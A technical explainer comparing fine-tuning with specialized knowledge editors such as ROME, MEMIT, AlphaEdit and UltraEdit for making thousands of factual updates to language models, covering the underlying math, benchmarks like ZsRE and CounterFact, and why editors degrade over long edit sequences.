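# Fine-tuning versus specialized knowledge editors for thousands of factual updates

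## What it means to change facts in a language model, and how success is scored

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, means changing chosen facts in a trained language model while leaving the rest of the model alone. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It learns to do this by training on a large body of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" as an example of a common fact that large models recall.

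Tim Cook was Apple's chief executive in 2022, but John Ternus replaced him on September 1, 2026, as ABC News reported in *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). A model whose training text ends before the announcement will still complete "The chief executive of Apple is" with Cook's name, because ordinary use does not change what the model learned in training. The model could be trained again on newer text, but *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes full retraining and continued pre-training as typically too expensive. Editing is meant to be a less expensive way to correct such facts.

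Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines an edit as replacing (s, r, o) with (s, r, o′). For example, s is Apple, r is "chief executive", o is Tim Cook and o′ is John Ternus. In practice, the editing software receives a prompt, "The chief executive of Apple is", and the new answer, "John Ternus".

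Real events seldom fit into one triple. Cook became executive chairman on the same day, which is a second edit. The editor that Meng and colleagues built also has to process "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" separately from "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", so one day's news about one company can easily require four edits.

### Weights, layers and training

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. GPT-J, an open model that many editing experiments use, has six billion of them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that their weights sit in a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds two things to it:

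h^l = h^(l−1) + a^l + m^l

The term h^l is the token's vector after layer l. The attention output a^l brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m^l comes from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one token position at a time and contains two large matrices:

m^l = W_out σ(W_in γ(h^(l−1)))

Here γ rescales the vector, W_in (the up-projection in some papers) turns it into a longer one, often four times as long, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W_out (the down-projection) returns the result to the original length. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W_out as a kind of lookup table. In this view, the vector that reaches W_out at the end of the word "Apple" acts as a key, and the output vector carries what the model has stored about Apple. The paper's editor, ROME, rewrites an entry in that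 table, and its successor, MEMIT, rewrites many at once. Both are specialized editors, methods designed only to change chosen facts in a trained model.

The general-purpose alternative is gradient descent, the procedure that originally trained the model. It works by lowering a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient indicates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. The procedure moves the weights a small step that way, computes the gradient again, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on new examples, starting from the trained weights. For the Apple edit, it would train the model on the prompt to raise the probability of "John Ternus".

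That objective has no term for any other fact. If a training step that makes "Ternus" more likely after "Apple" also makes it more likely after "Microsoft", the loss does not penalize the mistake. Constrained fine-tuning methods try to address this by limiting which weights can change, how far they can move, or how much other outputs can change.

Full fine-tuning moves every weight, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a widely used economy. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze an original matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

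W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. GPT-3 has vectors 12,288 numbers long. A square matrix of that width holds about 151 million numbers, while at rank 2, B and A together hold 49,152. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, BA can be permanently added to W₀ without slowing the model. LoRA reduces how many numbers are trained, but the change still acts on every input that passes through the matrix, so a low rank does not guarantee that unrelated answers will stay the same.

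### One edit and ten thousand

In a single-edit test, the researcher makes one change, scores it, and restores the original weights before making the next. Mass editing applies many edits in one operation. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies edits to the same model one at a time or in successive batches. After the last edit, the model should give the new answer for every edit in the series.

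Making thousands of edits is a different problem from making one because all the edits change the same weights. Suppose that each edit disturbs the answer to one unrelated question in 10,000. An ordinary test of a single edit would not catch this. But if the disturbances fall at random, 10,000 such edits would disturb about 63% of all unrelated answers, which can include the results of earlier edits. Ma and colleagues distinguish two ways a long series of edits can go wrong. New edits can interfere with old ones (catastrophic forgetting), or the accumulated changes can move the whole model away from its original state (model collapse).

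A method's success on single edits is a poor guide to its success on thousands, as ROME shows. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J one edit at a time, the model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99.9% of cases. In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues applied ROME repeatedly to the same GPT-J. Performance was stable up to 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. After 10,000 edits, the model preferred the new answer in 50.2% of cases, which is close to chance. ROME's inventors had built it to study how models store facts and said it was not a practical method for large-scale use.

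### Five measures

Researchers score an edited model on up to five properties. The table applies each to the running example.

| Measure | Other names | Test after the Apple edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Efficacy | "The chief executive of Apple is" should give John Ternus |
| Generalization | Paraphrase score | "Who runs Apple these days?" should give John Ternus |
| Locality | Specificity | "Apple has its headquarters in" should still give Cupertino |
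| Capability | General ability | Scores on general benchmarks should not fall |
| Portability | – | "Where did Apple's chief executive study?" should give the University of Pennsylvania |

Reliability is the share of edits that the model reproduces when given the edited prompt, and generalization is the share it reproduces when the prompt is reworded. Locality is the extent to which the model's answers about unedited facts stay the same.

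Reliability and generalization trade off against locality. A model that answered "John Ternus" to everything would have perfect reliability and generalization on this edit but poor locality, while an unedited model would lose no locality. In tests by Meng and colleagues, MEND, an editor that trains an auxiliary network to predict weight changes, scored almost the same as the unedited model after 10,000 edits to GPT-J. Its locality was 83.0, against 83.5 for the unedited model, and its reliability was 15.7, against 15.2.

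Capability scores measure damage that questions about individual facts would not reveal. Yang and colleagues average five benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a translation test. This average reliably detects a broken model, but it is poorly suited to detecting a few hundred newly wrong facts about technology companies.

Portability measures whether the model can use the new fact in reasoning. The question in the table takes two steps, from Apple to Ternus and from Ternus to his university. Ternus earned his engineering degree at the University of Pennsylvania in 1997, according to *Meet John Ternus, the 51-year-old former swimming champ* (Smith, 2026). A wrong answer is hard to interpret without also testing the second step by itself, since the model may never have stored where Ternus studied.

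### ZsRE and CounterFact

Most comparisons of editing methods use two datasets. The older one, ZsRE, was originally built for zero-shot relation extraction, the task of extracting a new type of fact from text without training examples of that type. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) took relations from the Wikidata knowledge base and paid crowd workers to phrase them as questions with a gap for the subject, such as "What is x's job?" This gave them 1,192 question templates for 120 relations, which they filled in to produce more than 30 million examples.

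Editing researchers later borrowed ZsRE's questions and answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, reworded the questions by back-translation (translating them into another language and back). To test locality, it used independent questions from ZsRE or from another question set, Natural Questions. Its new answers were another model's plausible guesses, which did not have to be true. The MEMIT paper instead used 10,000 real-world facts from ZsRE, so that the edits added correct information. Before editing, GPT-J already gave the requested answer to 26.4% of those prompts.

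Meng and colleagues built CounterFact for the ROME paper because they found ZsRE too easy a test. The unrelated questions in ZsRE come from a huge space of possible facts, but an edit is most likely to damage facts close to the one it changes. On ZsRE, the locality score of GPT-2 XL was 24.2 before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 after editing with any of seven methods, a range too narrow to show which methods do less damage to other facts.

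CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a false statement for the model to learn. The statements are deliberately false because a false answer starts out improbable, so success has to come from the edit. One record changes the football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender. It includes two reworded prompts, which may begin with an irrelevant sentence, and neighborhood prompts about other players who really are linebackers. The neighborhood prompts test locality where the edit is most likely to affect other facts, by showing whether it has taught the model that linebackers in general are goaltenders.

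The two datasets also use different criteria for success. The usual ZsRE test requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, while CounterFact requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one. Suppose that after the Apple edit the model gives "John Ternus" a probability of 3%, "Tim Cook" 2%, and an irrelevant continuation 40%. The edit would pass by CounterFact's criterion, even though a user would see neither name, and fail by ZsRE's.

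After 10,000 CounterFact edits, the fine-tuned GPT-J tested by Meng and colleagues passed the ranking test for 99.4% of edits, but its free-running text had become much more repetitive, with a score for variety of wording dropping from 622.4 to 293.9. Matching is a stricter test than ranking, but it also has lenient versions. Teacher forcing, for example, gives the model the correct preceding tokens of the answer when scoring each token.

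### The edit score and the trouble with locality

Many papers fold reliability, generalization and locality into one edit score, their harmonic mean. That is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 ZsRE edits and measured 99.9 for reliability, 97.0 for generalization and 35.6 for locality:

3 / (1/99.9 + 1/97.0 + 1/35.6) = 62.0

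The ordinary average of the same three numbers is 77.5. The harmonic mean is much closer to the weakest component, here locality, and improving the other two barely raises it. Raising both reliability and generalization to 100 would give a score of 62.4, while raising locality by ten points instead would give 71.0.

ZsRE locality is plain accuracy on unrelated questions, so the fine-tuned model's locality of 35.6 doesn't show severe damage. The original GPT-J answers only 27.0% of these questions correctly. An ideal editor that learned every edit and every rewording without changing any other answer would therefore have a locality of 27.0 and an edit score of 52.6. The fine-tuned model scored higher than this ideal editor because it had become better at answering unrelated questions, plausibly through practice with the format. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* similarly suggests that edits may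 have given the T5 models in its tests extra training in question answering.

Ma and colleagues define locality differently, as agreement between the model's outputs on unrelated inputs before and after an editing step. Under this definition, correcting a wrong answer on an unrelated input lowers the score. An unedited model therefore scores 100, whereas unedited GPT-J scores 27.0 under the ZsRE rule and 83.5 under the CounterFact ranking rule. Yang and colleagues report capability instead of locality in their main comparison. Locality scores from different papers, and any edit scores that include them, can be compared only if the papers used the same rule on the same prompts.

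The early case against fine-tuning rested largely on locality. Gangadhar and Stratos, who set out to overturn that case, describe the poor performance of naive fine-tuning as well known, "especially in locality". Changing the dataset, starting model or number of edits can move a score by tens of points even when the method stays the same. The question is therefore whether fine-tuning does as well as a specialized editor when the number of edits, model and scoring are the same.

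## How specialized editors write thousands of facts, and why they degrade

Most specialized editors protect the facts they aren't editing, which the fine-tuning loss does not do. They estimate which directions in a weight matrix the existing facts use, and steer the weight change away from those directions. Researchers call ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit locate-then-edit methods because they first pick the layers that seem to hold a fact and then solve for a weight change there.

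### Finding the key and the value

The choice of layers is based on causal tracing. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual statements, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector from the first run. Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of the lost points. The MLPs accounted for most of this effect, peaking at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

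Locate-then-edit methods read the key in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject. The words before the subject influence the key, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.

ROME has to find the value, the vector that W_out should return for this key, by gradient descent, because no formula gives it. With all the weights frozen, ROME puts a trial vector in place of the MLP's output at "Apple" and adjusts it until the model completes "The chief executive of Apple is" with "John Ternus". A second term in the loss penalizes changes in how the model continues "Apple is a", so that the model still treats Apple as a company. ROME therefore runs a small training loop for every fact, even though its weight update has a closed form.

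The key depends on the subject, not the relation. "The chief executive of Apple" and "the executive chairman of Apple" give the same key but need different values, and a matrix can return only one vector for each key. If both edits are in the same batch, the least-squares solution is a compromise between the two values. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) lists edits that share a subject among the cases its own editor handles poorly. The problem does not show up in CounterFact and ZsRE because each of their edits has a different subject.

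### The least-squares change

With keys and values in hand, the editor has to change W_out so that it returns the new values without disturbing the old ones. Meng and colleagues derive MEMIT's solution by assuming that training left the original matrix W₀ as the best least-squares fit to all the old pairs. If the columns of K₀ are the old keys and the columns of M₀ the old values, such a fit satisfies

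W₀K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

Now add the new keys K and new values M, and require W₀ + Δ to have the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. The same condition becomes

(W₀ + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + MKᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second, write C for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for M − W₀K, and solve for the change:

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Each column of R is the gap, for one edit, between the value the matrix should return and the value it returns now. Multiplying by Kᵀ pairs each gap with its key, and the product R Kᵀ is the direction that a plain gradient step on the new facts would take. The inverse shrinks the change along directions that many keys use. C records how heavily the old keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of everything a model knows, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that a sample of text produces. They multiply this estimate by a weight, typically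 15,000, which sets how much the old associations count relative to the new ones.

### A case with two dimensions

Suppose a key has two numbers and the output is one number, so the matrix is a row of two weights. One stored fact has the key (1, 0). A new fact has the key (0.8, 0.6), and its output must rise by 1.

A plain gradient-style change adds (0.8, 0.6) to the weights, in the direction of the new key. This raises the output at the new key by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, as required. It also raises the output at the stored key by 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, so the stored fact's output changes almost as much as the edited one's.

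With C built from the stored key, MEMIT's formula gives (0, 1.667) instead. The output at the new key still rises by 0.6 × 1.667 = 1, but the output at the stored key doesn't change. Multiplying C by any positive number gives the same result, because two weights can fit two facts exactly.

This protection covers only the facts in C. A third fact with the key (0, 1), missing from the sample, would move by 1.667 under the least-squares change but by only 0.6 under the gradient-style change. The more the new key resembles the stored key, the larger the least-squares change has to be. For a new key of (0.99, 0.14), the second weight would have to rise by about 7.

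Adding the third fact to C doesn't solve the problem, because the stored keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) fill both dimensions and leave no free direction for the edit. If all three facts have equal weight, the formula gives (0.4, 0.3), which raises the new output by only 0.5 and moves the stored facts by 0.4 and 0.3. Requiring the full rise of 1 brings back the gradient-style change (0.8, 0.6), which moves the stored facts by 0.8 and 0.6. No change is possible if the stored facts must stay exactly fixed. Least squares protects old facts by using directions their keys leave free, so it has no advantage over a gradient step once the keys fill the space evenly.

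### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit each add

The three editors each handle this conflict differently. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, but ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT adds the squared error of any miss to the total it minimizes. ROME's rule therefore gives an update for one fact in one layer, whereas MEMIT's softer rule gives a single formula for any number of facts.

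MEMIT also spreads the edits over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, it first finds the vector that layer 8 should output. It then changes layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current output of layer 8 and that vector, measures the remaining gap, changes layer 4 to close a fifth of it, and so on. Each matrix therefore changes less than it would if the whole edit were made in one layer.

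Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give preservation absolute priority. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, work out which directions these keys use, and build a projection matrix P that removes those directions from any change. In the first toy case, P would keep the second coordinate and delete the first. For a series of edits, they also add the keys of all earlier edits, K_p:

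Δ = R KᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K KᵀP + I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. Fang and colleagues prove that a change in the null space of the preserved keys (the directions those keys don't use) doesn't alter the outputs for those keys. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit's reliability was 98.9, compared with 65.7 for MEMIT.

Its locality stayed level on ZsRE, at 31.9 before editing and 32.6 after, but fell from 89.5 to 67.9 on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. The CounterFact score is better than MEMIT's 51.6, but far from the unchanged behavior that the proof describes.

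Part of the explanation is that the null space is normally empty. The 100,000 sampled keys far outnumber the dimensions of a key, and in practice they use every direction at least a little. AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how heavily the keys use it, is below 0.01, so every edit along such a direction slightly disturbs the preserved facts. In the BetaEdit paper, Liu and colleagues measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. It grew throughout and often exceeded the leakage from MEMIT, which doesn't use a projection.

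### Editors that compute the change in other ways

RLEdit, like MEND, trains an auxiliary network on many example edits to turn the gradient for a requested edit into an update with fewer side effects. RLEdit also gives the network the hidden state, the vector entering the matrix, and computes the final change by regularized least squares. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this approach because the network stays fixed while the model it was trained for keeps changing. The problem is worst in MEND, whose reliability on ZsRE with Llama-2-7B fell from 95 after one edit to 26 after ten and 0 after a hundred in tests reported in *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024).

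UltraEdit needs no auxiliary network and no labelled subject. For each edit it makes one forward and one backward pass and records two vectors at the answer's position: the hidden state h and the gradient at the matrix's output. It standardizes both with a mean and standard deviation that it updates over the whole series of edits. It then scales each gradient by the squared length of its standardized hidden state and solves for the change in one step:

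Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

The rows of H are the hidden states, and the rows of V are the scaled gradients. Apart from the orientation of the matrices, this is MEMIT's formula with C replaced by the identity and the optimized values replaced by gradients. Gu and colleagues justify dropping C on the grounds that standardization makes the old keys' covariance roughly an identity matrix. This argument is loose because their update rule uses the unstandardized hidden states in H.

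The running statistics matter, whatever the reason. Over 20,000 ZsRE edits, UltraEdit's reliability averaged 84.5 across three models. It fell to 36.2 without normalization and to 1.1 when the normalization statistics stopped updating. Gu and colleagues also built a benchmark of two million questions from Wikidata triples. On that benchmark, UltraEdit's reliability with Llama-3-8B was 85.7 after 20,000 edits and 83.5 after two million.

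Some editors store edits in a side memory and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook of internal vectors and substitutes a stored one when an input closely matches a past edit. WISE copies the W_out matrix of one later layer and trains the copy by gradient descent. For each input, a router measures how much the outputs of the copy and the original differ, and uses the copy if the difference exceeds the smallest one seen among the edits. To limit interference, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on its own randomly chosen subset of weights, and merges the results.

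After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues measured a locality of 100 for both GRACE and WISE. GRACE's reliability was 93, but its generalization was only 8, so its edits worked on little beyond the exact wording of the prompts. WISE scored 77 on reliability and 72 on generalization. However, a single side matrix fills up as edits accumulate. In tests by Gu and colleagues, WISE's reliability on Llama-3-8B was 40.9 after 20,000 ZsRE edits.

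These editors differ a good deal in what they need before they can make an edit.

| Method | Before the first edit | For each edit |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT | Choice of layers; covariance of keys at each layer, from sample text | Labelled subject; gradient descent to find the value |
| AlphaEdit | The same, plus a projection matrix for each layer | The same, plus the keys of earlier edits |
| MEND, RLEdit | An update network trained on example edits for that model | One gradient, passed through the network |
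| UltraEdit | Choice of matrices to edit | One hidden state and gradient; updated running statistics |
| WISE | Choice of layer; unrelated text to train the router | Gradient descent on the side copy |
| GRACE | An empty codebook | A further codebook entry |

The need for a labelled subject is restrictive because a news sentence may have several subjects or no obvious one, and reading the key at another token works badly. When Liu and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, reliability on Llama-3-8B was 54.7 after 300 CounterFact edits, compared with 96.8 using the subject token, and the model was unusable by 2,000 edits. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so their keys are nearly the same.

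### From gradual decline to collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) gave the first detailed account of how sequential editing with ROME fails, in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*. They edited GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but locality fell steadily and a growing number of earlier edits disappeared. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, the model lost nearly all its earlier edits, stopped accepting new ones and failed at ordinary language tasks. A single "disabling edit" caused this collapse. On average, such edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit.

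Later editors usually survive the first thousand edits, but their weights still drift. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derive how far the drift can go under three update rules:

- If the editor ignores its past edits, each change can be as large as the first, and the weights can grow in proportion to the number of updates.
- If it adds the keys of past edits to C, as AlphaEdit does with K_p, the matrix inside the inverse grows with every update. The change at step t shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the total grows at most logarithmically.
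- If each update also corrects the earlier ones, so that the result equals a single batch solution for all the edits so far, the total change stays below a fixed limit.

The last rule needs the original weights, to compute the keys and gaps, and one running matrix per layer, but it doesn't require storing every edit. With this rule, MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B one at a time. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th edit, reliability fell from 98.8 to 91.3 and the MMLU score from 72.5 to 70.5. The guarantee is exact only when each layer's edits don't depend on those in other layers, but in standard MEMIT they do.

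MEMIT with past keys still collapsed at around 6,000 edits, as its weights suddenly grew, despite the logarithmic bound on growth. That bound depends on the gaps in R staying limited in size. Once the model starts to fail, the gaps grow, and each correction is larger than the last.

The BetaEdit experiments help separate the effect of AlphaEdit's projection from that of its memory for past edits, because Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT the same memory. They made the edits one at a time and required the new answer to be the top prediction. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT's reliability was 87.1 and AlphaEdit's was 0. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit did better, scoring 95.9 to MEMIT's 74.5. The projection therefore does not consistently improve on the ordinary penalty for disturbing old facts.

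BetaEdit combines the two by restoring the penalty to AlphaEdit's objective and extending the projection to cover past edits. It recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits. It was the only editor in the comparison still working on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits, with a reliability of 73.2 and an MMLU score of 57.4, down from 59.0 after 5,000 edits. But its locality was 10.2, less than half of the unedited model's 21.8. A model can evidently keep its general abilities while losing many of the facts most closely related to the edits.

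Degradation seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the number of facts edited. Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, and measured a reliability of 0. Gu and colleagues used it to make 20,000 ZsRE edits to the same model in batches of 100, which is 200 updates, and measured a reliability of 74.3. The tests differ in other ways, but the results fit the theory that drift accumulates with each update. Applying corrections in weekly batches would take only 52 updates a year.

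But batching doesn't remove the limit. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code in batches of 100 edits. They closely matched the original scores for reliability, generalization and locality at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. On Llama-3-8B, reliability on CounterFact's ranking test fell from 99.3 at 2,000 edits to 49.0 at 5,000, about what guessing would give. By 10,000 edits, the model's MMLU score had dropped from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

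Some of their other results are harder to interpret. GPT-J's reliability was 48.3 at 5,000 edits but 97.8 at 10,000, and a model that had lost its edits would be unlikely to recover them. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9 for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits under a stricter test. The low score at 5,000 may therefore well be an artifact of the evaluation, a possibility Suresh and Hariharan leave open.

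They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when the probability-based scores were excellent. At first the unedited models did too, because of an apparent fault in the released text-generation code. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or another software fault was responsible.

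AlphaEdit also transferred unevenly to newer models, reaching 99.8 on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 applies a normalization step after each MLP, which rescales the output the editor has calculated, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the least-squares solution. AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3 as well, but this is weaker evidence against the method because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to chance in their setup.

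UltraEdit and RLEdit keep working much longer than the locate-then-edit methods. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the running statistics that both methods use, which the researchers call lifelong normalization. They made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 200 steps and scored the second half. Those edits succeeded more often when they followed the first half than when the first half was skipped. With ROME, by contrast, each edit makes the model harder to edit.

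Their explanation is that the normalization depends on an estimate of how gradients are distributed across edits, and this estimate improves as more edits arrive. Ma and colleagues prove that with a good estimate, successive changes become nearly orthogonal, so they interfere little with one another, and that the size of the changes stays bounded. Small changes keep the distribution stable, which keeps the estimate accurate.

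The proof assumes that all edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This fits a shuffled benchmark fairly well, but it fits news less well, because an election can produce hundreds of similar changes in a week and the next week's changes may concern something else. StableEdit, the editor Ma and colleagues derive from their analysis, starts with a warm-up on a small number of edits to improve the first estimates. The warm-up edits have to come from the same domain as the later ones.

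## Why fine-tuning lost the early comparisons: training on one edit at a time

Papers that propose a specialized editor usually include fine-tuning as a baseline, a simple method that the new one should beat. The usual baseline goes back to *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020), which recommended fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues changed chosen facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, and tried to keep its accuracy on all other facts.

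### A cap on how far each weight can move

Ideally, training would lower the loss on the changed facts while the loss on every other fact stayed close to its starting value. Checking the other facts at every step would be expensive, so Zhu and colleagues limited the weights instead:

minimize (1/m) Σ L(x; θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖∞ ≤ δ

The sum runs over the m training sentences for the changed facts. L is the loss, θ is the current weights, and θ₀ is the original weights. The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest change in any single weight, so no weight can move by more than δ. With δ = 0.001, a weight that starts at 0.250 must stay between 0.249 and 0.251. After every gradient step, the procedure moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

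The cap made a large difference. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT-Base on T-REx, a set of 34,039 facts from Wikipedia, until it answered 50.5% of the test questions correctly. They then changed 32 facts by training only the last of the model's 12 layers. Without a cap, the model gave the new answer for 82.5% of the changed facts but was right about only 1.1% of the others. With a cap, the figures were 77.8% and 43.4%.

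The result depends heavily on the cap δ. A BERT-Base without the T-REx training started at 28.9%. Training its first layer with a cap of 0.001 gave 15.6% on the changed facts and 27.8% on the unchanged facts, while a cap of 0.004 gave 71.3% and 17.7%.

The protection also weakened as the number of changes grew. With 512 changed facts, capped training of the first layer of the T-REx-trained model scored 72.9% on those facts and 21.1% on the unchanged ones, less than half the starting accuracy. Adding unchanged facts to every batch did not help much; the scores were 73.3% and 18.5%. Zhu and colleagues suspected that a single layer had too little capacity for so many changes.

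These runs made ten passes over the training data in mini-batches of 128 sentences, with about 28 sentences for each changed fact. The test questions used different wording from the training sentences, so the scores measure generalization. Later versions of the baseline dropped most of these features.

### How the baseline changed

Zhu and colleagues did not publish their code. *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024) cites this as the reason for using a re-implementation that Meng and colleagues had written for the ROME paper. That version trains W_out in one layer, on one prompt for one edit at a time. Meng and colleagues tested it with and without the cap, restoring GPT-J after each CounterFact edit:

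| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning, no cap | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, capped | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Both versions of fine-tuning learned almost every edit. Without the cap, however, the model also ranked the new answer above the original one for nearly 90% of neighboring subjects. With the cap, it failed on more than half of the reworded prompts.

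Meng and colleagues chose a very tight cap for GPT-J, 0.00005, after a small search on 50 records. Their learning rate was ten times larger, at 0.0005. They used the Adam optimizer, whose first step moves most weights by about the learning rate, so a single step could take most of the layer's weights to the cap.

Later papers call the capped version FT-L. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), FT-L trains the prediction at the end of the prompt to give every token of the answer a high probability at once. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead teach the model to produce "John" after the Apple prompt, and then "Ternus" after "John". If "John" and "Ternus" are one token each, FT-L's loss is lowest when each has a probability of one half, and the training doesn't teach the model to put "John" first or to follow it with "Ternus".

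Yang and colleagues describe FT-L slightly differently, as training on only the last token of the answer. Under either description, FT-L doesn't train the model to produce a complete answer of several tokens.

FT-M corrects this by training the same layer with the ordinary loss on the whole answer and ignoring the loss on the prompt. The developers of EasyEdit, a software library that many editing papers use, report that FT-M outperforms the FT-L code from ROME.

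FT-L can fail even without a long series of edits. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its reliability on Llama-2-7B was only 57 after one edit and fell to 24 after 1,000.

### Depth-first and breadth-first training

Yang and colleagues examined the code of existing baselines and found that the order of training was also unusual. The baselines typically trained on one edit until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never returned. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, which means that it passes over the whole set several times, usually in shuffled mini-batches. With three edits A, B and C and four training steps for each, the two orders might look like this:

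- Depth-first: A A A A, B B B B, C C C C
- Breadth-first: B A C, A C B, C B A, B C A

In the depth-first order, training on C can undo A without penalty, because A is no longer part of the loss. Breadth-first training returns to A in the next pass, so the model can relearn it.

An example with two weights illustrates the difference. Suppose edit A has the key (1, 0) and a target output of 1, while edit B has the key (0.8, 0.6) and a target output of 0. Starting from zero, training on A gives the weights (1, 0). Training on B then moves the weights along B's key to (0.36, −0.48), where B's output is 0. This reduces A's output from 1 to 0.36.

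Depth-first training stops there. Breadth-first training goes back to A and then to B on each further pass. A's output is 0.59 after the second pass, 0.74 after the third, and 0.99 after the tenth. The weights approach (1, −1.33), which satisfies both edits exactly.

Revisiting the edits does not protect facts outside the training set. In this example, the output for an unrelated fact with the key (0, 1) has changed by 0.48 after one pass and by 1.33 at the end. So breadth-first training can disturb other facts more than depth-first training does, even though it makes the edits more reliable.

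### The controlled experiment

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the order by making 1,000 edits with four existing fine-tuning methods, using three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and both ZsRE and CounterFact. They kept the batch size at 1 and changed only the order of training.

The four methods were FT-L, FT-M and two variants of LoRA. AdaLoRA gives more trainable parameters to the matrices it scores as most important, and RoseLoRA updates only a small selection of weights. The table shows the ZsRE results for Llama-3-8B, which had a capability score of 57.3 before editing.

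| Method | Order | Reliability | Generalization | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | Depth-first | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 |
| FT-L | Breadth-first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 23.5 |
| FT-M | Depth-first | 75.3 | 67.2 | 28.3 |
| FT-M | Breadth-first | 99.7 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| AdaLoRA | Depth-first | 3.8 | 3.3 | 44.8 |
| AdaLoRA | Breadth-first | 90.5 | 69.7 | 49.9 |
| RoseLoRA | Depth-first | 0.3 | 0.0 | 57.1 |
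| RoseLoRA | Breadth-first | 1.0 | 0.7 | 57.4 |

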